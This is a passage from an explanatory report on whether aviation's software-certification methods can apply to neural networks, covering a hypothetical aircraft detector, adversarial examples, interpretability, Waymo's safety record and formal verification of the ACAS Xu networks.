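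Developers can't trace a neuron in the detector to a particular requirement, which is a more basic reason to doubt that any of these measures can replace structural coverage. When tests never run a line of ordinary code, developers go back to the requirements to find out why. If a neuron never activates, they can look for an image that activates it, but finding one would tell them little about whether the network does what it should.

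### Behaviour nobody asked for

The leftover ground-test routine in the pitch computer violated innocuity, the property that nothing beyond the requirements can do unacceptable harm. An engineer could find the routine because it was a separate piece of code with no corresponding requirement. Unwanted behaviour in a trained network is not contained in a separate piece that an engineer could find this way.

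Suppose the people who labelled the detector's training images often overlooked aircraft cut off by the edge of the frame. Training then rewarded the network for ignoring those aircraft. The same weights that detect aircraft in the middle of the image may also produce this blind spot, so developers can't simply delete it. Vidot and colleagues conclude that developers can't use their usual activities to guarantee that a network has no unintended behaviour, and mention mislabelled data, bias and inadequate training as possible causes. The National Academies committee considers it impossible at present to inspect the inside of a large network for errors and gaps in coverage.

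Developers can test for such behaviour, and in this case a tester who moved aircraft towards the edge of the frame would soon notice the blind spot, but would need a reason to try that. Engineers can also try to prove limits on a network's output or install a separate component to override it. Both methods control kinds of harm that somebody has identified, whereas innocuity covers everything the specification didn't ask for.

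### Shortcuts and changed conditions

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason, like the hospital watermarks the chest X-ray classifier relied on.

Held-out tests usually fail to reveal a shortcut because developers take the test data from the same collection as the training data. A watermark that goes with the diagnosis in the training images also does so in the test images, so the classifier scores well on both. The detector could make a similar mistake if its developers filmed staged encounters in which the other aircraft always flew at about the camera's height. In level flight, every aircraft would appear close to the horizon, and the network might give too little weight to anything higher or lower. Developers can test for a suspected shortcut by changing only that feature, for instance by covering the watermark or pasting an aircraft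 into another part of the sky, but this will not reveal shortcuts they do not suspect.

Distribution shift means that the conditions in use differ from those in the data. The racing drone that lost to human champions after the organisers altered the track shows how little change it can take. The arithmetic is easiest to see with the detector. Suppose it misses 1 percent of aircraft against the sky and 20 percent of aircraft against mountains. If 95 percent of the aircraft in the test images are against the sky, the overall miss rate is

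0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

On a mountain route where 60 percent of aircraft appear against the terrain, the same network misses 12.4 percent.

A larger test set wouldn't help. Vidot and colleagues describe mathematical bounds on the difference between the error rate a developer measures and the true one. The simplest kind, for n independent held-out examples, is

P(|true rate − measured rate| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

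With 100,000 test aircraft and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.43 percentage points, so the developers can be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is between 1.5 and 2.4 percent. That rate is for aircraft drawn at random from the same source as the test images. The bound doesn't apply to the mountain route, so the 12.4 percent there doesn't contradict it.

In this example the developers could find the problem by reporting results for the two backgrounds separately, but some events are too strange for anyone to plan for. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an accident that no test set would contain. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked and struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. A person driving the taxi would probably never have seen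 such an accident either, but would have known that someone was under the car.

The harm also depends on how the rest of the system uses the network's outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the timeline of the 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her more than five seconds before impact, but its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. The changing labels were a perception problem, but discarding her earlier movements was an ordinary design decision that engineers could have questioned in a hazard analysis.

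Ideally, a network would recognise unfamiliar input and hand over to something safer. The aircraft would need this most when the network receives images that its developers poorly understand. The National Academies committee says it is difficult to determine with existing methods whether the training data cover a new input well.

### Small changes that fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a large mistake. In the committee's illustration, AlexNet correctly identifies a photograph of a school bus, but identifies it as an ostrich after a change too small for a person to notice.

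A network is vulnerable to this because it adds up contributions from many pixels. For example, a neuron might multiply each of a million pixel values by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and add the results. If random noise raises or lowers every pixel by one level of brightness, most of the effects cancel out, and the sum typically changes by about 0.001 × √1,000,000, or 1. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise the pixels with positive weights by one level and lower the others by one level. The picture looks the same as it does with random noise, but all the effects now push the sum in the same direction, so it changes by 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000.

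Tests with random noise are less reassuring than they seem, because they show that the network tolerates typical disturbances but reveal very little about the worst one.

One common defence is to create such examples during training and teach the network the right answers. Another is to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the output for a given image. The National Academies committee wrote in 2025 that researchers had made progress against attacks that slightly change pixels, but that more sophisticated attacks kept appearing and defence remained difficult. Attackers can also change the physical scene, for example by putting a pattern on an object, which a limit on pixel changes doesn't describe well.

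How much this matters for an aircraft is debatable. Durand and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could affect how images form across a whole airport or airspace, although they still want networks to tolerate the small variations of normal operation. They also point out that most proofs deal with noise in individual pixels and don't cover changes in brightness or scale, which are much more common in flight. A proof that the output stays the same near a given image is only helpful if the output was right to begin with, because a detector that misses a glider with high confidence, whatever the noise, is also robust in this sense.

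### Two arguments that go too far

A trained network can be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. People sometimes claim that aviation's methods fail for AI because AI is non-deterministic, and Zietsman writes that the requirements break down at the system level for this reason. Many language models are non-deterministic because their operators have them choose each word partly at random. But a developer can freeze the detector's weights after training, and the calculation from pixels to boxes then contains no random step. Durand and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic models. Vidot and colleagues treat deterministic behaviour as a classical implementation concern, alongside limits on memory and computing power.

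Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. A processor that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may not always add them in the same order. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the order, though this slows the calculation somewhat.

If a network keeps learning in service, the version in flight may differ from the version that was tested. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report from an aerospace research institute whose project included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that finish learning during development.

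The code that runs a frozen network can also meet aviation's requirements for code. It must multiply and add the right numbers within a fixed time, which engineers can specify, trace and test. As Aravantinos and Diehl point out, training changes the values in memory, not the code. The detector's developers could therefore show that the aircraft computes exactly what the trained network specifies, but not that those computations detect aircraft. Zietsman himself quotes a report for EASA that describes the link between requirements and implementation as statistical. That describes the problem better than randomness does, because a frozen network can make the same mistake every time.

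The number of parameters isn't decisive either. Vidot and colleagues note that avionics has long used databases and configuration files, and aviation has a separate standard, DO-200B, for handling aeronautical data. A terrain database with one height every 100 metres over an area 1,000 kilometres square holds 100 million numbers, four times as many as the detector. But an inspector can compare any of them with a survey, just as an engineer can check a lift coefficient by repeating the measurement. An error in one height affects only the warnings near that place, whereas changing one weight in the detector may affect its results for almost any image.

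Size still makes the work harder. No one could check 100 million heights by hand, so engineers rely on automatic comparisons and on the quality of the original surveys. They can do this because they know what each number should be.

### Reading reasons out of the weights

If researchers could work out from a network's weights why it produces its outputs, much of the gap would close. Suppose they could show that the detector responds only to a pair of wings joined to a fuselage, anywhere in the image and against any background. Engineers could review that description as they would a low-level requirement. Even without an image of a flying-wing aircraft, they could see that the detector might miss one because it has no distinct fuselage.

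Interpretability research, which studies how networks arrive at their outputs, offers several kinds of partial answer. A local explanation covers one output. For example, AVSI describes techniques that highlight the areas of an image that most influenced the output, so an accident investigator could see whether the detector was responding to an aircraft or to a cloud beside it. But the highlighting doesn't show what the network detected in those areas, and a bird's wings might be highlighted in the same way as an aircraft's. Innocuity would require a global explanation, which tries to describe the network's behaviour as a whole.

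Researchers have made more progress in finding concepts inside networks, meaning patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person would recognise. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this work and judge it "still some way" from what assurance needs. One difficulty, the National Academies committee explains, is that researchers can easily see that a network extracts informative features from images, but it is hard to determine how those features are defined and where they stop. A pattern that is active for all the aircraft a researcher tries may also be active for kites, or inactive for gliders. *TRACE* pointed out that such structure also isn't in a form anyone can check. An assurance argument needs that check, and also some reason to believe that the identified features account for all of the network's behaviour.

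Durand and colleagues think engineers should treat the network as a black box. They argue that there are too many architectures, changing too quickly, for anyone to certify each one by examining its internals, and that restricting aviation to interpretable networks would rule out some that might make flying safer. They would define the operating conditions, estimate how often the network fails across them, and accept it if the rate is low enough, much as engineers accept hardware. Explanations would still be useful for development and accident investigation.

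Their proposal is strongest when the network's reliability target is modest. In their automated landing example, the vision system is allowed to fail to detect the runway once in 10,000 approaches. By the rule of three, about 30,000 representative approaches without a failure would support that with 95 percent confidence. Their method needs far fewer because it selects which cases to simulate. The estimate still depends on a realistic simulator and the right mix of conditions, so distribution shift can make it wrong.

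An autonomous vehicle calculates its actions from a model of its surroundings, so the model has to be accurate. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that this accuracy can't be assured when a learned perception system builds the model. If the required failure rate is one in 10,000, an engineer might reasonably side with Durand and colleagues. If the detector is the cargo aircraft's only protection against a collision, the target is closer to one failure in a billion hours, which black-box testing can't demonstrate. Durand and colleagues don't rely on testing for that, because their landing system also has conventional monitors.

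## Why did AI developers build without these methods?

The developers of the aircraft detector could not have traced 25 million weights to requirements. But they could have listed the hazards before choosing a network, asked someone outside the team to check their work, and recorded which version each aircraft carried. None of these steps requires understanding individual weights, so the technical mismatch explains only part of why most AI developers worked without aviation's methods.

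Developers may have considered and rejected these methods, never encountered them, or had no way to apply them. People often confuse these explanations, although each fits some developers much better than others.

### Tasks that nobody could specify

Computer vision is the clearest case in which developers had no way to apply the methods. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that the obstacle is the task, not the network. For decades, engineers tried to break recognition down into steps they could program, such as finding edges, joining them into outlines and comparing the outlines with stored shapes. Trained networks then outperformed these programs using steps that nobody had designed.

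Some prominent defenders of rigorous engineering concede that traditional critical-systems engineering is inadequate for self-driving cars and similar machines. Sifakis and Harel (2022) write in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that it can't deal with the complexity of these machines' surroundings. Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for developing ways to check automatically that a design meets its specification.

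The methods are also expensive, and their cost rises steeply with a program's size and required reliability. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, estimates that they suit only programs of up to several hundred thousand lines. The A340's flight-control software, with 132,000 lines, is within that range. Developers of larger systems usually aim for good performance and acceptable availability instead. These systems may fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. Most programmers have therefore never used aviation's methods. AI companies mostly grew out of this wider software industry, so many of their developers had never used them either.

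### When mistakes are cheap

Search, advertising and translation were among the first big commercial uses of machine learning. If people click on 2.0 percent of the adverts a system selects, and a new network raises this to 2.2 percent, revenue grows by a tenth, even though 97.8 percent of the adverts still get no click. The wrong choices hurt nobody, and if the new network does worse, the company can switch back within minutes. A year spent on meeting aviation's objectives would have cost a great deal and prevented no accidents, so leaving the methods out was sensible here, even for a developer who knew them well.

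According to the National Academies committee, research on AI for physical systems has generally lagged behind work on information retrieval, language and games. The field therefore developed its habits in areas where mistakes did little harm. For example, Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher on the committee, says his field has generally looked at a system's average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about its accuracy in the worst case (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

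These two measures can favour different systems. Suppose developers test two pedestrian detectors on 10,000 people, 100 of whom use wheelchairs:

| | Missed, wheelchair users | Missed, everyone else | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 1% |
| Detector B | 2 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 2% |

Detector A wins on the benchmark because it makes half as many mistakes, but a safety engineer would reject it because it misses four out of five people in wheelchairs.

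George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says safety engineers also limit a system to conditions where it is safe enough, while machine learning researchers try to build one model that works everywhere. Dietterich adds that companies often collect training data as a side effect of ordinary business. This works well for an online shop, whose purchase records come from the customers it wants to advertise to, but less well for a car, because ordinary driving produces many hours of data on clear roads and very little on children running into the street.

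Developers of self-driving cars also worked differently from aviation engineers, even though they knew from the start that a mistake could kill someone. Low stakes can't explain the difference in their case.

### Nobody had to approve the release

Unlike aircraft manufacturers, American car makers don't need a regulator's approval before they sell a new design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve new vehicle systems in advance, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the agency's standards, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterwards. States can add their own conditions. No agency had to approve search engines or translation services.

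The technical mismatch between neural networks and safety standards kept networks out of the most critical aircraft functions because a regulator had the power to refuse them, as a comparison with cars shows. Aravantinos and Diehl wrote in 2018 that engineers could not use machine learning for the most critical functions under either DO-178C or ISO 26262, the car industry's own safety standard. The technical problem was the same under both standards. But an aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that its evidence is good enough, while American law does not require a car company to follow ISO 26262. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

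This explains how developers could release such systems, but it doesn't show that they ignored safety engineering. A company can do a hazard assessment without an official requiring it. An approval requirement mainly gives the company a strong financial reason to do the assessment and have someone independent check it.

### A product that changes every month

Approval also fits badly with how software companies work. A regulator approves a particular design, and the manufacturer has to justify each significant change to it. A web company may release several versions a day. Developers of learned systems benefit from frequent releases because they keep finding situations that the training data didn't cover, and each one is a reason to retrain.

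Waymo's trouble with school buses shows both the appeal of quick software updates and the problem with them. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm. In autumn 2025, driverless Waymo taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the defect was in software versions released from 20 August 2025 until a new version on 5 November. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

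Engineers could have looked for this conflict without examining the model's weights. "The car passes a stopped school bus" is an obvious entry in a hazard assessment, and the next step is to ask which of the car's other goals might cause this. Waymo may well have asked this and misjudged the answer, as Boeing did with MCAS.

Waymo updated the whole fleet by 17 November and filed a recall in December for just over 3,000 vehicles. The repair was quick because no regulator had to approve the new software first, but it may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

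Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from driving. In late 2025 Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week. If the company changed its software every month, each version would drive under 9 million miles, far short of the 275 million miles without a death in the RAND calculation. At 2 million miles a week, one version would need more than two and a half years to drive that far. A company that depends on monthly releases therefore has a reason to oppose having to get each version approved, even if it understands aviation's methods.

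### Two professions that rarely met

Other developers probably never encountered the methods. The National Academies committee describes "minimal interaction" between the machine learning and safety engineering communities. Finding 1-1, which the committee considers its most important, is that the two communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile these differences if machine learning is to improve safety-critical systems. The committee also thinks machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks carefully. Jonathan How of MIT, another member, wants companies to teach safety regulations to the engineers they already employ, which suggests many of those engineers don't know the regulations.

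This is an expert committee's judgement, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many developers had heard of hazard assessments, or how many would have carried one out if they had known about them.

Safety engineers, for their part, avoided AI, partly because their own standards discouraged it. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, and other industries have adapted it. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The committee suggests that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and fly-by-wire controls SIL 4. The standard also rates how suitable various software techniques are for each level, and the 2010 edition rates artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

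This concerns only one use of AI, and a developer who can justify a technique that the standard does not recommend may still use it. But the standard has no procedure for showing that a trained network is safe, so a safety engineer who wanted to use one had very little guidance. The committee notes that some industry standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning, and that many others don't address it directly. Most of what safety engineers know about preventing design mistakes depends on having a written specification.

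ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, began to address this in 2024 with TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give it the properties it needs. For Class III, they know of no sufficient methods. TR 5469 also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions during operation from AI that only helps engineers during development.

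The aircraft detector would belong in Class II at best, and its developers would have to show which additional methods make up for the missing low-level requirements. TR 5469 is non-binding guidance, so it doesn't provide a route to certification, but it gives engineers a way to discuss a learned component with an assessor, which they mostly lacked before.

### The people who tried early

A few engineers worked on certifying neural networks long before the current boom. Aravantinos and Diehl cite a 1996 list of what a standard for networks in safety-critical systems should require. In 1999, other researchers adapted the traditional "waterfall" process, in which developers finish each stage before starting the next, for developing networks. In 2004, researchers applied software engineering principles to networks, particularly to make their development reproducible.

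Aravantinos and Diehl find that these efforts identified problems that still matter but did not solve them. The 1996 list covered traceability only indirectly and included no solution. The 1999 process described activities so informally that developers could interpret its requirements almost as they liked. The solutions from 2004 hardly match how developers build networks now.

NASA went further and, in the 2000s, flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. In one set of tests, engineers simulated a jammed control surface on the tail, and pilots flew in formation with and without the network's help. The network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but pilots also tended to set off rolling oscillations as they tried to correct the aircraft's movements.

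Several things probably kept this work marginal. The network kept learning in flight, which weakened the evidence from ground tests. An undamaged aircraft flies well with conventional controls, so the network would be useful only in a rare emergency, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Until networks became good at vision, after 2012, they could do little that conventional software couldn't, so manufacturers had little reason to pay for a difficult certification. By then, most of the people building networks worked for internet companies and had no connection with the earlier research.

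The engineers who did this early work knew aviation's methods and tried to apply them to neural networks, but did not succeed.

### Sifakis's case against self-driving cars

The developers of self-driving cars are more likely than any other AI developers to have considered these methods and rejected them. Their industry already had a safety standard, and many of them worked with people who had used it.

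*Can We Trust Autonomous Systems* (Douglas, 2019) reports a 2019 lecture in which Sifakis compared these developers with the aerospace and rail industries and made four criticisms. The first was that manufacturers had not made their cars "safe by design". They used end-to-end learning, in which a network converts sensor data directly into driving commands. In a conventional design, engineers can write requirements for each step, such as detecting a cyclist, predicting her path and choosing a speed, but an end-to-end network has no such separate steps.

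Sifakis's second criticism was that manufacturers treated a large number of miles without an accident as proof of safety. His third was that public authorities let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. He repeated the third criticism in his slides for a 2023 talk, *AI: Where We Are, Where Are We Going?*, adding that there were no standards for AI applications. Without a standard, a manufacturer that certifies its own vehicles also chooses the criteria. His fourth criticism was that manufacturers changed critical software after selling the car. Tesla, for example, sent out updates about once a month. Sifakis contrasted this with aircraft makers, who buy enough microprocessors in advance for an estimated 50 years of production so they don't have to change the hardware.

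Some of this is overstated. Self-certification applies to every car sold in the United States and is much older than self-driving technology. Aircraft software also changes in service, as when Airbus replaced version L103+ with L104. The difference is that an aircraft manufacturer has to justify a change before the aircraft flies with it. Not every company uses pure end-to-end learning. Sifakis and Harel name Waymo as an example of it, but Waymo's recall documents describe a rule about priority vehicles that engineers had designed.

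The criticism of mileage as proof is harder to answer, although Sifakis and Harel themselves see simulation and testing as the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system. They object that nobody has defined which situations the tests must cover. Without such a definition, a million miles on the same sunny roads could count for as much as a million miles in every kind of weather.

Sifakis and Harel also describe how people in the field justify abandoning established practice. Some want to go ahead and accept the risks because the benefits will be so great, and others consider rigorous methods unsuited to such complex systems. People who reject the methods for these reasons must know something about them. But Sifakis and Harel are critics, and their description doesn't show how many developers think this way. Overconfidence also played a part. Sifakis's 2018 paper quotes Elon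 Musk, who in June 2016 called autonomous driving "a solved problem" and expected it within two years.

### What the road record supports

The best reply to Sifakis is that driverless cars now have a good safety record. Nobody certifies human drivers to one failure in a billion hours. If driverless taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, keeping them off the road until someone can explain the weights of their neural networks would also lead to deaths.

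The most recent peer-reviewed comparison is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

The study's main improvement is to compare Waymo with people driving at the same times and places. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles by day and 8 at night. If they drive 95 percent of their miles by day, their average is

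0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.3

A taxi fleet that drives 30 percent of its miles at night has a harder task. Human drivers with that mix of miles would average

0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 8 = 3.8

If the fleet has 0.7 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 70 percent below the simple average but 82 percent below the matched one. Scanlon and colleagues made this adjustment with real traffic counts and found that human drivers with Waymo's mix of times and places would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

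Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than these matched drivers (95 percent confidence interval, 77 to 88 percent) and 90 percent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78 to 100 percent). An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes.

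Researchers outside the company reached a similar conclusion but found a smaller effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there.

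The way the researchers made the comparison may explain some of the gap. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) objects that Waymo doesn't compare its taxis with other new cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that made this comparison. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

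Empty cars matter more, because a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) looked at fairly severe crashes and found that somebody was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. About half the driverless cars were empty. When they carried passengers, somebody was hurt in 44 percent of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

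This allows a rough check on Waymo's result. If every taxi had carried a passenger, injuries might have been 44/28, or about 1.6, times as common. Waymo's injury crashes would then rise from 18 to about 28 percent of the human rate, still a reduction of 72 percent. This is only an indication, because the samples differ and trips with passengers may follow different routes. But the advantage looks too large to result from empty cars alone.

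Deaths are still too rare for a comparison with human drivers. At the national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about a one in four chance of covering 127 million miles without a death. The record is also too short to show whether the cars meet aviation's target. At 25 miles an hour, 127 million miles is about five million hours of driving. Even with no dangerous failure in that time, the company could claim with 95 percent confidence only that such failures occur less often than about once every 1.7 million hours.

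Waymo's record doesn't apply to other companies either. American rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Jang avoided this problem by using reports from all the companies to compare types of crash instead of frequency. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This is encouraging, but it can't show whether a particular company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

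Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions taxis that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. Nobody was injured in the six school-bus incidents in Atlanta, so they would not appear in any of these statistics, although an aviation investigator would treat such events as warnings.

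Finally, a record from one set of roads may not apply to another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period IIHS studied, although 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Waymo later began driving on freeways, but in November 2026 California barred its cars from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped its freeway service nationwide and issued a recall. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but more than 100 million miles of mostly safe driving on city streets had not shown how the cars would behave there.

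## Can mathematical proof replace an understanding of the network?

Formal verification of a network means proving that for every input in a stated region, the output has a stated property. For the aircraft detector, the proof might show that the network still draws a box around a glider in every image that differs from one photograph of it by at most one level of brightness per pixel. There are too many such images to test one by one, but the proof covers them all, including any adversarial examples. Static analysis provided roughly the same kind of assurance for the A340's flight software. Formal verification also doesn't require anyone to know what the individual weights mean, so it might avoid the problems of traceability.

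### A proof for two neurons

Suppose a tiny network receives an aircraft's heading error x, from −10 degrees (left of course) to 10 degrees (right of course), and calculates the size of the error. It has two neurons. Each passes on a positive result unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, a rule called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 12. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron could have. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 10, so y must lie between 0 and 20. The bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to give 10 at once, which would need x to be 10 and −10 at the same time.

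Splitting the problem into cases gives a tighter bound. If x is zero or positive, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 10, so y is at most 10. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 10, so y is again at most 10. This proves the property for every heading error in the range.

Each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and 300 can produce up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

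Verification tools avoid most of the cases by using better bounds. Between −10 and 10, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 10)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (10 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 10)/2 + (10 − x)/2 = 10

The two x terms cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. The lines preserve the fact that both neurons depend on the same x, which interval bounds discard. In a larger network the lines are often too loose, so a tool splits on a few neurons, draws new lines for each case, and drops any case where the bound already proves the property.

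### The networks that replaced a table

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its developers had stored the best advice for a huge number of situations in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

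Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these prototype networks with a program called Reluplex. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a neuron's output temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs it, and splits into cases only when it has had to repair the same neuron several times. Five of the ten properties show the range of results:

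| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "no turn" stays below a limit (a low score is good) | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "no turn" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
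| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "no turn" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

For the first property, Reluplex split about 1.5 million times across the 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. Reluplex's refutation produced a specific input for which the network disagreed with the table. This confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown, and the developers could retrain the network to correct it.

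These times are now out of date. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verification tools on the same set of problems under time limits. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within 116 seconds, proving 139 of the properties and refuting 47. One tool, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first thirty problems.

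ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to formal verification. Its networks have few inputs, all of them physical quantities. The table also serves as the detailed specification that the aircraft detector lacks, because each entry gives the correct advice for a particular situation.

### Proved properties and a collision

Even so, the proved properties did not show that the networks prevent collisions. The property "never advise 'no turn' when an intruder is approaching from directly ahead" concerns a single decision, but a collision depends on a sequence of decisions, each of which changes where the aircraft are when the next one is made.

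Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole sequence. They made assumptions that favoured the networks: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the networks on every input instead of reasoning about the neurons.

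The analysis starts from every situation in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. It works backwards, one second at a time, to find the earlier situations that could lead there. If a chain of these situations reaches back to one where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision. When Bak and Tran found such chains, they made the grid finer until they had examples in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

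These were early prototype networks, so the result may not hold for later versions of ACAS Xu. It still shows that a list of true statements about a network can leave out the hazard, much as the 737 MAX software met its requirements while the aircraft was unsafe.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers were slow, limited to small, simple networks, and unable to scale to real aerospace models. The first two criticisms are now partly out of date. The winner of the 2026 competition, a tool called α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds of the kind in the heading example and runs them on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. "Solved" includes refutations, however. The tool proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied widely between types of network:

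| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
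| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The traffic-sign row counts as 80 percent solved, although the tool proved no network robust. The largest network has a perfect score partly because some of its 18 problems alter only one pixel, which probably leaves most of its neurons fixed on or off. Difficulty therefore depends less on a network's size than on how many of its neurons could switch within the region.

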